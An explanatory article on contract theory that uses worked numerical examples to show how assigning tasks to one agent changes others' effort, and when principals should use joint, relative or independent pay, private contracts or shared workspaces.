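# How assigning a task to one agent changes the effort of others, and how rewards should respond

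## How can one agent's task change another agent's effort?

A principal is a person or organisation that assigns tasks and sets the rewards for them, and an agent is a person or AI system that carries out a task. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies dealings between the two, starts from a problem called moral hazard. The agent may shirk because effort is a burden, most of its benefit goes to the principal, and the principal cannot observe it directly. Bengt Holmström analysed this problem for a single agent in 1979 and for teams in 1982. Computer scientists have since joined economists in studying which members of a team a principal should pay, and how much. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) surveys their results.

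Feldman points out that in a team, an agent's best choice depends on what the others do. A principal who gives a task to one agent can therefore change how hard another works, even without changing the other's pay. This is an effort spillover. It can raise or lower the other agent's effort, and in the simplest model the direction depends only on how the tasks fit together.

### The smallest bonus that makes an agent work

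In that model, each agent either works at a cost or stays idle for free. The probability that the project succeeds depends on who works. The principal sees only whether it succeeded, so pay can depend only on that. *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2014) allows for some chance of success even when nobody works, and assumes that the principal "can pay the agents but not fine them", a restriction economists call limited liability. Without it, the principal could recover any overpayment in bonuses by fining the agents after each failure.

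Suppose the agent receives a bonus b if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. Write c for the cost of effort, p₁ for the probability of success if he works and p₀ for the probability if he stays idle, holding everyone else's choice fixed. Working leaves him with b × p₁ − c on average. Staying idle leaves him with b × p₀, because an idle agent still collects the bonus when the project happens to succeed. He works if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which gives

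b ≥ c / (p₁ − p₀)

The smallest sufficient bonus is thus the cost of effort divided by the agent's marginal contribution, the increase in the probability of success due to his effort. If effort costs 6 and raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the bonus is 6 / 0.2 = 30. An agent who makes the effort then expects 9 in pay, which leaves a surplus of 3 after the cost of effort. The principal must leave him this surplus because he could expect the same 3 without making any effort.

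In *Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022), Dütting, Ezra and colleagues prove that no contract gets the same work for less than one that pays only for success. Paying an agent after failure makes idleness more attractive, so for each euro paid after failure, the principal has to add a euro to the success bonus to keep the agent working. The paper also shows that a bonus fails to motivate an agent only when effort is costly to the agent but doesn't make success more likely. The model remains the standard starting point in work as recent as *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (2026).

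### Two tasks and four bonuses

Now put two agents on the project, with one task each and an effort cost of 6 apiece. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| | Success if nobody works | if one works | if both work | Bonus an agent needs if the colleague is idle | Bonus if the colleague works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 30 | 15 |
| Substitutes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 15 | 30 |

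The two projects are equally likely to succeed when neither agent works, and equally likely when both do. They differ only in what one agent achieves alone. Under complements, a lone worker adds 0.2 to the chance of success and a second worker adds 0.4, so an agent's effort is worth more, and requires a smaller bonus, when a colleague also works. Under substitutes, the lone worker adds 0.4 and the second adds 0.2, so the two bonuses are reversed. The first agent's skill and cost of effort are the same in every cell of the table, but filling the second task halves the bonus needed to motivate him under complements and doubles it under substitutes.

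Suppose the principal has promised the first agent a bonus of 20 and leaves it unchanged when she offers the second agent 30, which is enough to make the second work whatever the first does. If their efforts are complements, the first agent was idle before because he needed a bonus of 30, but he now works because he needs only 15. The probability of success rises from 0.1 to 0.7. The second agent's own effort adds 0.2, and the first agent's response adds the other 0.4. If their efforts are substitutes, the first agent was already working, and the probability of success was 0.5. The second agent's effort would raise it to 0.7 if the first kept working, but the first stops, so the probability remains 0.5 even though the principal has promised a second bonus.

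A spillover on output is a change in results that one agent's work causes while the other's effort stays the same, whereas a spillover on effort is a change in what the other agent chooses to do. Output can spill over without any effect on effort. Suppose the probability of success were 0.1 if neither agent worked, 0.4 if one did and 0.7 if both did. Each agent would add 0.3 and need a bonus of 20 whether or not the colleague worked. One agent's work would then raise the other's expected pay by 6 without changing his effort.

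*Incentive Design with Spillovers* (Dasaratha, Golub and Shah, 2026) makes the same distinction for effort that varies continuously. An agent's marginal productivity is the first derivative of team performance with respect to his effort. Whether his effort changes a colleague's depends on the cross-derivative, which measures how much an increase in his effort changes the colleague's return to effort. The distinction matters in practice because a manager who watches only results would not notice that one agent in the substitutes project has started working and another has stopped.

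### What makes tasks complements or substitutes

Interchangeable agents are complements if each additional worker adds more to the result than the one before, and substitutes if each adds less. When agents differ, they are complements if an agent's marginal contribution to a larger group is at least as big as his contribution to any smaller group inside it, and substitutes if it is at most as big. Mathematicians call the function from groups to results supermodular in the first case and submodular in the second. *Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that removing an agent can only make the remaining agents cheaper to motivate if they are substitutes, and can only make them more expensive to motivate if they are complements. With complements, the chance of success may also collapse when only part of the team works.

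The same tasks can make agents' efforts complements or substitutes, depending on how the tasks combine. Babaioff and colleagues give each agent a subtask that succeeds or fails independently, and compare a project that needs every subtask to succeed with one that needs only one success. Suppose there are two agents, and each subtask succeeds with probability 0.8 if its agent works and 0.4 if he does not. If both must succeed, as in a relay, an agent's effort raises the project's chance of success by 0.16 when his colleague is idle and by 0.32 when his colleague works. If one success is enough, as with a backup, the increases are 0.24 and 0.08. The two projects therefore call for opposite pay adjustments, even with the same two people. Team composition can have a similar effect. In *Optimal Team Composition*, Glover and Kim (2020) assume that efforts are substitutes in a team of similar specialists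 and complements in a cross-functional team, so in their model the principal determines which applies when she assigns people to teams.

The effect compounds with more agents. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024) uses a project that succeeds only if every task does. A task always succeeds if its agent works and has an even chance of succeeding if the agent doesn't. With three agents and an effort cost of 1, an agent needs a bonus of 8 to work if both colleagues are idle, 4 if one works and 2 if both do.

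When tasks are complements, an agent's effort can also depend on what he expects the other to do. If both agents in the two-task example are offered a bonus of 20, each works if he expects the other to work and idles otherwise. Both working and both idling are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent gains by changing his choice alone. Babaioff and colleagues let the principal suggest the better equilibrium and assume that the agents follow. Winter instead looks for bonuses under which the only equilibrium is for every agent to work. In the example, this requires a bonus slightly above 30 for one agent, who then works regardless of what the other does, and slightly above 15 for the other, who can count on the first to work.

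Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2009), in *Treating Equals Unequally*, tested whether people respond to these differences, using teams of three at the University of Bonn. Each player chose whether to spend 90 Taler, the laboratory's currency, on effort. Two of the treatments paid the three players 3, 4 and 5 Taler for every unit the team produced and differed only in the production schedule. As the number of workers rose from zero to three, output went from 20 to 40, 65 and 100 under complements, and from 20 to 55, 80 and 100 under substitutes. If both colleagues work, the effort of the player earning 3 Taler per unit adds 35 units under complements, worth 105 Taler to him, and 20 units under substitutes, worth 60. A player who cares only about money should therefore spend the 90 Taler under complements but not under substitutes.

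Each of these treatments had 36 players. The low-paid players regularly worked under complements, and the teams came close to full effort, while effort was significantly lower under substitutes. Participants earned about 7 euros on average, and they chose "effort" by pressing a button that cost them money rather than by doing actual work. The experiment is good evidence that people follow incentives when they are shown the numbers, but weaker evidence about workplaces, where nobody tells workers exactly how output depends on effort.

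### Five channels

In all of these examples, one agent's task changes another's effort through production, which doesn't require any social feeling between them. Gould and Winter (2009), in *Interactions between Workers and the Technology of Production*, make this point with a model in which workers care only about income, and they find that the records of baseball players from 1970 to 2003 are consistent with the model.

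The pay formula can link agents whose tasks are unrelated. Agents who share in a common result may be tempted to free-ride on each other's work, and an agent whose pay falls when a colleague does well benefits when that colleague does worse.

Effort also depends on whether agents can see each other work. Winter shows that the principal can pay less when complementary agents move in sequence. In the two-task example, suppose the second agent has a bonus of 15 and sees the first agent's choice before making his own. He will work only if the first does. If the first agent idles, the probability of success now falls from 0.7 to 0.1 instead of to 0.3, so a bonus of 10 is enough to keep him working. When agents are substitutes, the same visibility can weaken incentives. A second agent with a bonus of 20 would work if the first idled and idle if the first worked. The probability of success would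 be 0.5 either way, so no bonus could get the first agent to work.

Assigning a task can also change other agents' effort when only one agent can be given the task, because the assignment denies it to the others or spares them from it. In *Task assignment as dynamic incentives*, Ji and Vong (2025) study a manager who must give one unpleasant task to some worker in each period. The manager can reward a worker by sparing him the task, but another worker must then do it. One worker's incentives therefore affect another's, even though their outputs are independent.

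Finally, agents can affect each other's effort through social pressure. *Peer Pressure and Partnerships* (Kandel and Lazear, 1992) analyses how shame, guilt, norms and mutual monitoring might sustain effort in firms where profit sharing alone would allow too much free-riding. In a virtual workplace, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Rassenti found widespread shirking under team pay, and strong evidence that peer pressure can counter it even when monitoring is anonymous and workers never meet.

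Pressure of this sort can reverse the effect of production. An agent in the substitutes project needs a bonus of 30 beside a working colleague and 15 beside an idle one. Suppose he would pay 4 to avoid the shame of idling while his colleague works. His net cost of effort beside a working colleague then drops from 6 to 2, and the bonus he needs there falls to 10, less than the 15 he needs beside an idle one. This fits the observation by Goerg and colleagues that peer pressure can make an agent's incentive rise with the number of colleagues at work, as complementary tasks do.

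## Should agents be paid for their own, their joint or their relative results?

So far the principal has seen only whether the whole project succeeded. If she can also see how each agent's task turned out, she has to decide which results to pay for. Under independent pay, an agent's pay depends only on his own result. Under joint pay, it rises when his colleagues do well, and under relative performance evaluation (relative pay), it falls.

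### When a team shares everything it produces

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmström identified a weakness of joint pay in a team whose members see only its total output and divide all of it among themselves. Border (2004), in notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, restates the problem and fills gaps in the original proof. In the argument below, x is the team's output in euros and sᵢ(x) is member i's share of it.

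1. Effort is efficient when a little more of it would add exactly as much to output as it would cost the member who makes it.
2. Each member compares that cost with his own pay. If an extra euro of output raises his share by sᵢ′(x) euros, he stops where sᵢ′(x) times the extra output equals the extra cost.
3. He therefore chooses the efficient effort only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, meaning that he receives the whole of the last euro.
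4. The shares always add up to x, so the slopes sᵢ′(x) add up to 1. They cannot all equal 1 if the team has more than one member.

These steps assume that shares change smoothly with output, but letting shares jump does not help if members can vary their effort by small amounts. Suppose output falls one euro short of the efficient level. Any member could have caused the shortfall and saved almost a euro's worth of effort. To deter all n members, the rule must therefore cut each member's share by almost a euro, but the team has only one euro less to share out.

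The loss can be large when a team splits its output equally. Suppose a member who makes effort a adds 100a euros to output and bears a cost of 50a² euros. The efficient effort is 1, which produces 100 euros at a cost of 50. With n members, each receives only 100/n euros for a unit of effort and so chooses a = 1/n. The team then produces 100 euros, however many members it has. Four members could have produced 400 euros and kept 50 each after the cost of effort, but with an equal split they keep about 22 each. A fifth member would lower the effort of the other four from 0.25 to 0.2, even though his work doesn't affect their productivity.

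Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) conclude in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, a survey of five decades of research, that free-riding may matter less when tasks are complementary. In an extreme case, output depends only on the lowest effort in the team, so a member who slackens wastes his colleagues' work as well as his own. Even his share of that loss is then enough to deter him.

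### The outsider who breaks the budget

Holmström's remedy was to bring in an outsider who does none of the work and to stop requiring that the members' pay add up to output. In the four-member team, the outsider could take all the output and pay each member an amount equal to total output minus 300 euros. Each member then earns one more euro for every euro he adds to output, so he makes the efficient effort. Output is 400 euros, each member receives 100, and the outsider breaks even.

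Holmström used this to explain why the owners of a firm are often not the people who work in it. An owner who only absorbs surpluses and shortfalls does not need to know about daily operations. Alchian and Demsetz had argued in 1972 that a team needs an owner to watch its members, but Fleckinger and colleagues point out that this does not explain why so many firms belong to outside shareholders who know little about those operations.

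The arrangement can violate limited liability, because each member would owe the outsider 100 if output fell to 200. The outsider also profits from failure, since if one member idles, output drops to 300, the members receive no pay and she keeps everything. She could offer a member 60 to idle, which is more than the 50 he would give up.

The outsider could avoid the debts by setting a target, paying each member 100 if output reaches 400 and nothing otherwise. But a member who expects the others to idle will idle too, because reaching the target alone would take more effort than the payment is worth to him. Bad luck could also make a hard-working team miss the target. And after a shortfall, the members would all rather divide what they have produced than hand it over to the outsider, so the threat of paying them nothing works only if they cannot renegotiate.

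Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that an outsider does not generally restore efficient effort when team members are risk-averse. Risk aversion can, however, help a team manage without an outsider. What Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract punishes every member but one when output is low. The spared member collects what the others lose, so the budget still balances. A sufficiently risk-averse member fears the likely punishment more than he values the small chance of a windfall. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, find that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the principal observes only joint output.

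### Filtering out shared luck

Suppose the principal can see each agent's result. Two agents have separate projects, and each project succeeds with probability 0.6 if its agent works and 0.3 if he idles. Effort costs an agent 6. If the principal pays each agent for his own success alone (independent pay), the bonus has to be 6 / (0.6 − 0.3) = 20 to make him work, so a working agent expects to receive 0.6 × 20 = 12. The principal could instead pay an agent only if both projects succeed (joint pay), or only if his own succeeds and his colleague's fails (relative pay).

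Fleckinger and colleagues compare these schemes by the fraction by which idling reduces an agent's chance of the bonus. The expected pay needed to make him work equals the cost of effort divided by that fraction. With independent pay, idling cuts his chance from 0.6 to 0.3, a reduction of one half. Effort costs 6, so his expected pay must be 6 / 0.5 = 12. The principal therefore does best to attach the bonus to the combination of results whose probability idling reduces by the largest fraction.

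If the two projects' luck is independent, idling halves an agent's chance of a bonus under all three schemes. Suppose instead that both projects depend on the same market. Whatever the agents do, this raises the probability that both succeed by 0.03 and lowers the probability of each of the two mixed results, in which one project succeeds and the other fails, by 0.03. Idling then cuts the chance of a relative bonus from 0.21 to 0.09, or 57 per cent, and the chance of a joint bonus from 0.39 to 0.21, or 46 per cent. The table gives each working agent's expected pay, including the case where one project's good luck tends to be the other's bad luck.

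| | Independent pay | Joint pay | Relative pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 20 | 33.33 | 50 |
| Expected pay, unrelated luck | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Expected pay, shared luck | 12 | 13 | 10.50 |
| Expected pay, opposing luck | 12 | 11 | 13.50 |

Relative pay is cheapest when luck is shared, because an agent who succeeds while his colleague fails probably did not owe his success to the market. When agents are risk-averse, it also spares them some risk for which the principal would otherwise have to compensate them. In the working-paper version of his article, Holmström (1981) concluded that "competition per se is worthless." The benefit of relative pay comes entirely from better information about effort.

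A tournament is a cruder form of relative pay, in which the agent with the better result wins a prize and a coin toss settles ties. The prize in this example would have to be 40, so each agent would expect 20, much more than under independent pay, because an agent who fails can still win. By the survey's formula, a tournament costs less than independent pay only if the principal mistakes two failures for two successes more than about two-thirds of the time. She might still prefer a tournament if she can rank the agents but has no reliable absolute measure of their results.

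### Help, sabotage and a colleague's effort

The pay formula also determines how one agent responds to another. With the relative bonus of 50, effort increases an agent's expected pay by 10.50 if his colleague idles but by only 6 if his colleague works. With the joint bonus of 33.33, the increase is 3 if his colleague idles and 6 if his colleague works. Getting one agent to work therefore weakens the other's incentive under relative pay (their efforts are substitutes) and strengthens it under joint pay (their efforts are complements), even though each project depends only on its own agent.

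Agents can choose whether to help or sabotage each other, as well as how hard to work. Suppose luck is shared, both agents work, and one can reduce his colleague's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3. Under relative pay, this sabotage raises his own chance of the bonus from 0.21 to 0.39, which is worth 9 to him, while his own honest effort is worth only 6. The same sabotage would cost him 6 under joint pay and make no difference to him under independent pay. Helping a colleague has the opposite effects, so an agent on relative pay loses money by doing it. A smaller relative bonus would make sabotage less attractive, but would also leave the agent with too little reason to work.

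Lazear analysed this kind of sabotage in 1989. Fleckinger and colleagues count the possibility of help and sabotage among the reasons for joint pay, and cite an experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011) in which participants sabotaged one another. The savings from filtering out luck are therefore safest where agents cannot affect each other's results, as with salespeople who serve similar customers in different regions.

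### Agents who keep working together

Joint pay looks weak in the example with shared luck, where it costs 13 per agent against 10.50 for relative pay. Another weakness is that both agents idling is also an equilibrium, because an agent who expects the other to idle gains only 3 from effort that costs 6. When the same agents meet repeatedly, however, this second equilibrium becomes useful, because each can threaten to switch to it.

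Che and Yoo showed this in 2001, using a model in which agents see each other's effort and the principal fixes one pay scheme for the whole relationship. Suppose each agent works as long as both have always worked, and idles forever once either has shirked. An agent who shirks then saves the cost of effort today but loses his colleague's effort in every later period. Let δ be the value an agent places today on a euro that he will receive next period. In the survey's version of the model, the joint bonus falls to

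c / [(p₁ + δp₀)(p₁ − p₀)]

where c is the cost of effort and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of success with and without it. For δ = 0.9, this gives a bonus of about 23 instead of 33.33. Expected pay falls from 13 to about 9, which is less than relative pay costs. In this example joint pay becomes the cheaper scheme once δ exceeds about 0.48. If the two agents met only once, a bonus of 23 would not get either of them to work, so the saving comes entirely from the threat.

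Repetition does not make relative pay more effective, because a colleague who idles in retaliation makes the shirker more likely to win. It can even make relative pay fail if the agents agree to idle. Each keeps 4.50 after the cost of effort when both work, but 9 when both idle. In a single encounter the agreement would break down, because an agent who worked while the other idled would keep 13.50. Agents who meet indefinitely can sustain it by threatening to go back to work, provided δ is at least 0.5. The survey cites fruit pickers who colluded in this way under relative pay.

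### Collusion

Agents can also collude against relative pay without seeing each other's effort or meeting more than once, if they can make binding promises. In the example, suppose they agree that whoever wins the bonus of 50 will give the loser 15. An agent who expects his colleague to idle then gains nothing by working, and both agents are better off if both idle than if both work. To make them prefer both working to both idling, the principal would have to raise the relative bonus to 200 and expect to pay each agent 42. She would do much better to return to independent pay at 12.

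Joint pay is more robust, because an agent who shirks lowers his colleague's income, and two agents who bargain with each other will take this into account. If they see each other's effort and can make enforceable agreements about it, the principal can lower the joint bonus to 22.22. If their luck is unrelated, this reduces expected pay from 12 to 8. She can't go lower, because the agents would then be better off if both idled, and they could enforce an agreement to do so.

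Peer reports are also vulnerable to collusion. If teammates see each other's effort, the principal can ask each of them whether the other worked, cover an agent's cost of effort when his colleague vouches for him, and add small rewards for reports that fit the results. If the agents act separately, both work for an expected payment of 6 each, which just covers their cost of effort. If they collude, they can idle, vouch for each other and collect the money. Fleckinger and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why firms hesitate to base pay on peer evaluations.

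In *Decentralization and Collusion*, Baliga and Sjöström (1998) study agents who work in sequence, share information that the principal lacks and can collude. Limited liability restricts the payments the agents can make to each other, so the principal cares how they divide the surplus. In this model, she can influence that division by choosing how to delegate.

### When each scheme wins

Fleckinger and colleagues assume that the principal wants both agents to work and ask which scheme achieves this most cheaply. Their main answers are these:

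| Circumstance | Scheme it favours |
|---|---|
| One agent's effort improves a colleague's result | Joint |
| One agent's effort worsens a colleague's result | Relative |
| Agents share the same luck | Relative |
| One agent's good luck is the other's bad luck | Joint |
| Agents can help or sabotage each other | Joint |
| Agents see each other's effort, meet repeatedly or can pay each other | Joint |
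| Agents dislike unequal pay | Joint |
| Agents enjoy earning more than others | Relative |
| The principal's own effort matters, or she judges results subjectively | Relative |
| Agents can sell their output elsewhere, or work mainly to impress future employers | Independent |

The entries on a colleague's result concern how one agent's effort affects another's output. The survey calls efforts complements when one agent's effort makes the other's success more likely, whether or not it increases the other's return to effort. The colleague's success is then partly evidence that the agent worked, so it makes sense to reward the agent for that success. If the agent's effort instead takes customers away from the colleague, the colleague's failure is better evidence that the agent worked.

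Relative pay helps when agents cannot trust the principal to pay promised bonuses, because joint pay would require her to pay two bonuses at once. If she keeps her word only to preserve future cooperation, the largest joint bonus she can credibly promise an agent is half the largest relative bonus. A tournament also removes her incentive to underrate everyone, because she owes the same prize whoever wins. If an agent could leave and sell a successful result elsewhere, he must receive at least that price whenever he succeeds, which leaves less room to vary his pay with a colleague's result.

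These circumstances often occur together, and the table does not show how to weigh them. Salespeople in one shop share luck, which favours relative pay, but they also see each other every day, which favours joint pay. In the repeated example above, the better scheme depended on δ and on how strongly luck was shared. Many firms combine schemes, for instance by giving employees shares in the company while having them compete for promotion. Fleckinger and colleagues note that theorists have largely neglected how best to mix them.

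### Ratings in place of bonuses

Some principals, such as government agencies, can offer little in bonuses, and their employees work largely to advance their careers. In *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, Yildirim (2026) asks how such a principal should rate its employees. In the model, an agent's measured output is the sum of his talent, his effort and luck. The principal commits to a rule that turns everyone's output into ratings, and employers then pay each agent according to the talent they infer from the ratings. An agent works harder when his future wage depends more strongly on the evidence of his effort.

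A colleague's strong result affects the agent's wage in two opposing ways. If the two come from the same pool of recruits, it suggests that the agent is talented too, but also that his own good result came from talent and not from effort. The optimal confidential rating, which only the agent's own prospective employers see, scales the best estimate of his talent and the evidence of his effort so that they vary equally, then gives them equal weight. Yildirim calls the rating team-based if on balance it rewards strong results by colleagues, and relative if it penalises them. When agents' luck is unrelated, the rating is team-based if an agent's output reflects luck more than talent, and relative if it reflects talent more. Shared luck pushes the rating towards relative, as it does with bonuses.

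Yildirim then lets each agent's output also depend on β times the average effort of his colleagues. Software developers who review each other's code would have a positive β, and medical residents who compete for time in the operating room would have a negative one. A colleague's good result is now evidence that the agent worked harder if β is positive, and less hard if it is negative. A higher β therefore always moves the confidential rating towards a team-based one. Where talent and unrelated luck matter equally, the rating would ignore colleagues if β were zero, so any positive β makes it team-based and any negative β makes it relative. In other cases, a weak spillover may shift the weights without changing the type of rating. For example, when an agent's own work is measured precisely, the best rating can still be relative even if β is slightly positive.

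The finding does not hold for public ratings. With public ratings, if all agents have the same cost of effort, the principal should publish all results for any moderate β, positive or negative. Public ratings never produce more effort than the best confidential ones, so the principal prefers confidential ratings. The agents prefer public ones because they expect the same wages for no more work.

These exact results assume that talent and luck are normally distributed, and Yildirim's only evidence is anecdotal. Microsoft stopped ranking employees against each other after reports that its best developers avoided working together, and began to assess what each employee contributed to others' success. Google, Meta and Amazon have strengthened relative evaluation since 2022. These cases fit the theory but do not test it, because the firms differ in many ways besides their effort spillovers.

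### Measuring groups or individuals

So far the principal's measurements have been taken as given, but measuring each person's work can be expensive. *Monitoring Teams* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2021) studies a principal who chooses which agents to measure together. Each agent has his own task. The principal can make only a limited number of checks, and each check reveals only whether everyone in a group completed their tasks.

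Suppose four agents each complete their task with probability 0.6 if they work and 0.3 if they do not. Effort costs two of them 4 and the other two 6. If the principal only needs everyone working to be one of possibly several equilibria, it doesn't matter how she groups the agents for joint bonuses. A larger group is less likely to earn its bonus, but the bonus is larger by exactly enough to offset this, so total expected pay is always 40. The survey reaches a similar conclusion that wherever joint pay is optimal, the principal loses nothing if she can't tell individual results apart.

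The conclusion changes if working must be the only equilibrium, as in Winter's model. Some agents then need bonuses large enough to make them work without counting on their colleagues. In this example, each colleague an agent cannot count on halves the difference his own effort makes and doubles the bonus he needs. The principal pays least by giving these larger bonuses to the agents with low effort costs and letting the others rely on those agents to work.

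| Groups, by members' effort costs | Total expected pay |
|---|---|
| 4, 4, 6 and 6 together | 132 |
| 4, 4 and 6 together; 6 alone | 72 |
| 4 with 4; 6 with 6 | 60 |
| 4 with 6; 4 with 6 | 56 |
| Each agent alone | 40 |

Individual measurement is therefore best when it is feasible. Otherwise the principal should use every check she has, keep the groups as equal in size as possible and mix agents with high and low effort costs in each group. If the work process allows her to group only neighbouring tasks, she may not be able to mix agents this way, and should then tend to put those with high effort costs in smaller groups. In the example, splitting the agents into groups of three and one would beat the two unmixed pairs if the higher effort cost were above 12.

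Halac and colleagues also consider a cheaper alternative, in which the principal draws one agent at random, checks his work separately and pays him a bonus only if he succeeded. This would bring the cost back to 40 with only two groups. But it works only if she can set up the check after the agents have chosen their effort or can hide from them whom she will check. Halac and colleagues doubt that real organisations can often do either.

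## Can rewarding one agent more make another work less?

In the complements project from the first section, the chance of success is 0.1 if neither agent works, 0.3 if one does and 0.7 if both do. Effort costs each agent 6, so an agent needs a bonus of 15 if his colleague works and 30 if his colleague doesn't. Each agent therefore cares about the other's bonus, because he can infer from it whether the other will work. A larger bonus for one agent often makes the other more willing to work, but it can make the other stop working when agents can see each other's effort.

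### Why identical agents may need unequal pay

Suppose the principal offers each agent a bonus of 16. If both work, each expects 5.20 after the cost of effort, and if both idle, each expects 1.60. Both agents prefer the first outcome, but an agent who works while his colleague idles expects to lose 1.20. An agent will work only if he is at least 87.5 per cent sure that his colleague will too.

The principal can remove the doubt with the unequal bonuses from the first section, slightly over 30 for one agent and slightly over 15 for the other, for a total of about 45. Equal bonuses would have to be slightly over 30 each, or about 60 in total, because both agents idling remains an equilibrium at any equal bonus between 15 and 30. Winter showed in 2004 that if tasks are complements and everyone can see the contracts, the cheapest way to make universal effort the only equilibrium is to pay identical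 agents differently.

With more agents, the principal puts them in an order and pays each one just enough to make working worthwhile when everyone before him works and everyone after him idles. In Winter's three-agent project from the first section, where effort costs 1, the bonuses are 8, 4 and 2, a total of 14. Equal bonuses would have to be 8 each, or 24 in total.

A small difference in effort costs can decide which agent gets the large bonus. Suppose one agent's effort costs 6 and the other's costs 5.90. As in the previous section, the principal gives the large bonus to the agent with the lower cost, so the second agent receives 29.50. If his cost rises to 6.10, she gives the large bonus to the first agent instead, and the second agent's bonus falls to 15.25 even though his work has become slightly harder.

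Guaranteeing effort is expensive. Bonuses of 15 each would be enough if the principal could rely on the agents to choose the better equilibrium. If success is worth 100 to her, she expects to keep 49 with these cheap bonuses when both agents work, but only 7 when both idle. With the unequal bonuses, both agents are certain to work and she expects to keep 38.50. She should choose the unequal bonuses if she thinks the chance of both agents idling under the cheap ones is more than one in four.

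In *Monitoring Teams*, Halac and colleagues give another reason to want a single equilibrium. The principal doesn't have to assume that the agents correctly guess what the others will do. She only has to assume that they are rational, know that the others are rational, know that the others know this, and so on. In the two-agent project she can assume even less, because the better-paid agent can ignore his colleague, and the other agent only has to see that the better-paid one has enough reason to work.

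### Keeping agents unsure of their rank

The case for unequal pay depends on agents knowing each other's contracts. In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (2020), Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport find that a principal who can make her offers privately should pay identical agents the same.

Their scheme can be described as a deal of numbered cards. The principal draws a number from 1 to 10, tosses a coin to decide which agent gets it, and gives the other agent the next number up. Each agent sees only his own card. Card 1 carries a bonus of 30, card 11 a bonus of 15, and every other card a bonus of 20, with a few cents added to each bonus to break ties.

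1. An agent with card 1 works whatever his colleague does.
2. An agent with card 2 knows that his colleague is equally likely to hold card 1 or card 3. A colleague with card 1 certainly works, so the chance that his colleague works is at least one half. His own effort then adds at least 0.3 to the chance of success on average, and a bonus of 20 covers its cost.
3. An agent with card 3 knows that his colleague is equally likely to hold card 2 or card 4. A colleague with card 2 works, by the previous step, so a bonus of 20 is again enough. The same reasoning applies to every card up to 10.
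4. An agent with card 11 knows that his colleague holds card 10 and will work, so he needs only 15.

Both agents therefore work, and each has a bonus of 20 nine times out of ten. The two bonuses total 40.50 on average, compared with 45 when contracts are public. Adding more cards brings the total as close to 40 as the principal likes.

The saving arises because an agent needs a smaller bonus the more confident he is that his colleague will work, but each gain in confidence reduces the bonus by less. An agent who is sure his colleague will idle needs 30, one who thinks the odds are even needs 20, and one who is sure his colleague will work needs 15. Public contracts give one agent complete assurance and the other none, so the bonuses total 45. If both agents instead think the odds are even, the total is 40.

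For any number of identical agents, each agent's bonus approaches the team's total cost of effort divided by how much the whole team raises the chance of success. In Winter's three-agent project, this is 3 / 0.875, or about 3.43 each, for a total of about 10.30 instead of 14.

Private offers also remove the sudden jumps in pay. If effort costs one agent 6 and the other 7, public contracts would pay them 30 and 17.50, while the best private bonuses are about 20.80 and 22.50. With private offers, the agent with the higher cost gets the higher bonus, though his bonus is smaller in proportion to his cost. The principal should openly rank the two agents only if one agent's cost is at least four times the other's.

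Halac and colleagues find that, in their model, an employer discriminates between identical workers only if contracts have to be public. They infer that pay transparency rules may fail to reduce discrimination, or else that firms discriminate for reasons other than providing incentives cheaply. In this example, secrecy lowers the workers' combined bonuses by about 5 for the same work. Risk-averse workers could still be better off, because secrecy removes the arbitrary differences in their pay.

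The scheme fails if agents can prove to each other what they have been offered. There is then an equilibrium in which everyone shows his contract, because colleagues would assume the worst about anyone who refused, and the principal does no better than with public contracts. The authors suggest that this may help explain why many American employers discourage or forbid discussion of pay. The scheme also requires agents to reason through many steps, whereas public bonuses of 30 and 15 require only one inference. An agent with card 10 works only because he trusts a chain of inferences that starts with card 1, and a colleague who fails to follow the chain can break it.

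### When agents can see each other work

Hiding pay saves the principal some money, but letting agents see each other's effort can save her more. As the first section showed, bonuses of about 10 and 15 are enough when the second agent sees what the first has done, because the second would idle if the first did. The table compares the bonuses for the same project, leaving out the few cents needed to break ties.

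| Arrangement | Bonuses | Total | Could both agents idle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay, relying on the better equilibrium | 15 and 15 | 30 | Yes |
| Equal pay, public contracts | 30 and 30 | 60 | No |
| Unequal pay, public contracts | 30 and 15 | 45 | No |
| Private contracts, uncertain rank | nearly always 20 and 20 | about 40 | No |
| Second agent sees the first's effort | 10 and 15 | 25 | No |

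Winter (2006), in *Co-location and Incentives*, extends the last arrangement to larger teams. An agent keeps working because everyone who learns that he has idled will idle too. His bonus therefore equals his cost of effort divided by how much the chance of success would fall if he and all those colleagues idled. In the three-agent project, if each agent sees the one before him, the bonuses are about 1.14, 1.33 and 2. The first agent needs the smallest bonus because his idleness would spread the furthest.

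The third agent can respond to the first without watching him. If the first idles, the second sees it and idles, and the third responds to the second. Winter proves that this indirect information is worth as much to the principal as direct observation. A chain in which everyone sees only his immediate predecessor is therefore as cheap as any arrangement, while a team in which nobody sees anyone is the most expensive. Unreliable visibility also helps. In the two-agent project, if the second agent has an even chance of seeing what the first did, and works when he sees nothing, the first needs a bonus of 12. This saves 3 compared with closed offices, more than half of the 5 saved by an open workshop.

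Winter uses this to explain why firms move people from private offices into shared rooms. He cites Teasley and colleagues (2002), who found that software teams in shared "war rooms" were twice as productive as similar teams in conventional offices. He also cites Heywood and Jirjahn (2004), who found less absence among blue-collar workers in small teams than among similar workers on their own. Both findings fit his theory, but people who share a room can also talk, help each other and learn from each other, so neither finding shows that the threat to stop working made the difference. The theory supports putting people who handle different stages of one product in the same room, because their tasks are likely to be complements.

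### When a larger bonus backfires

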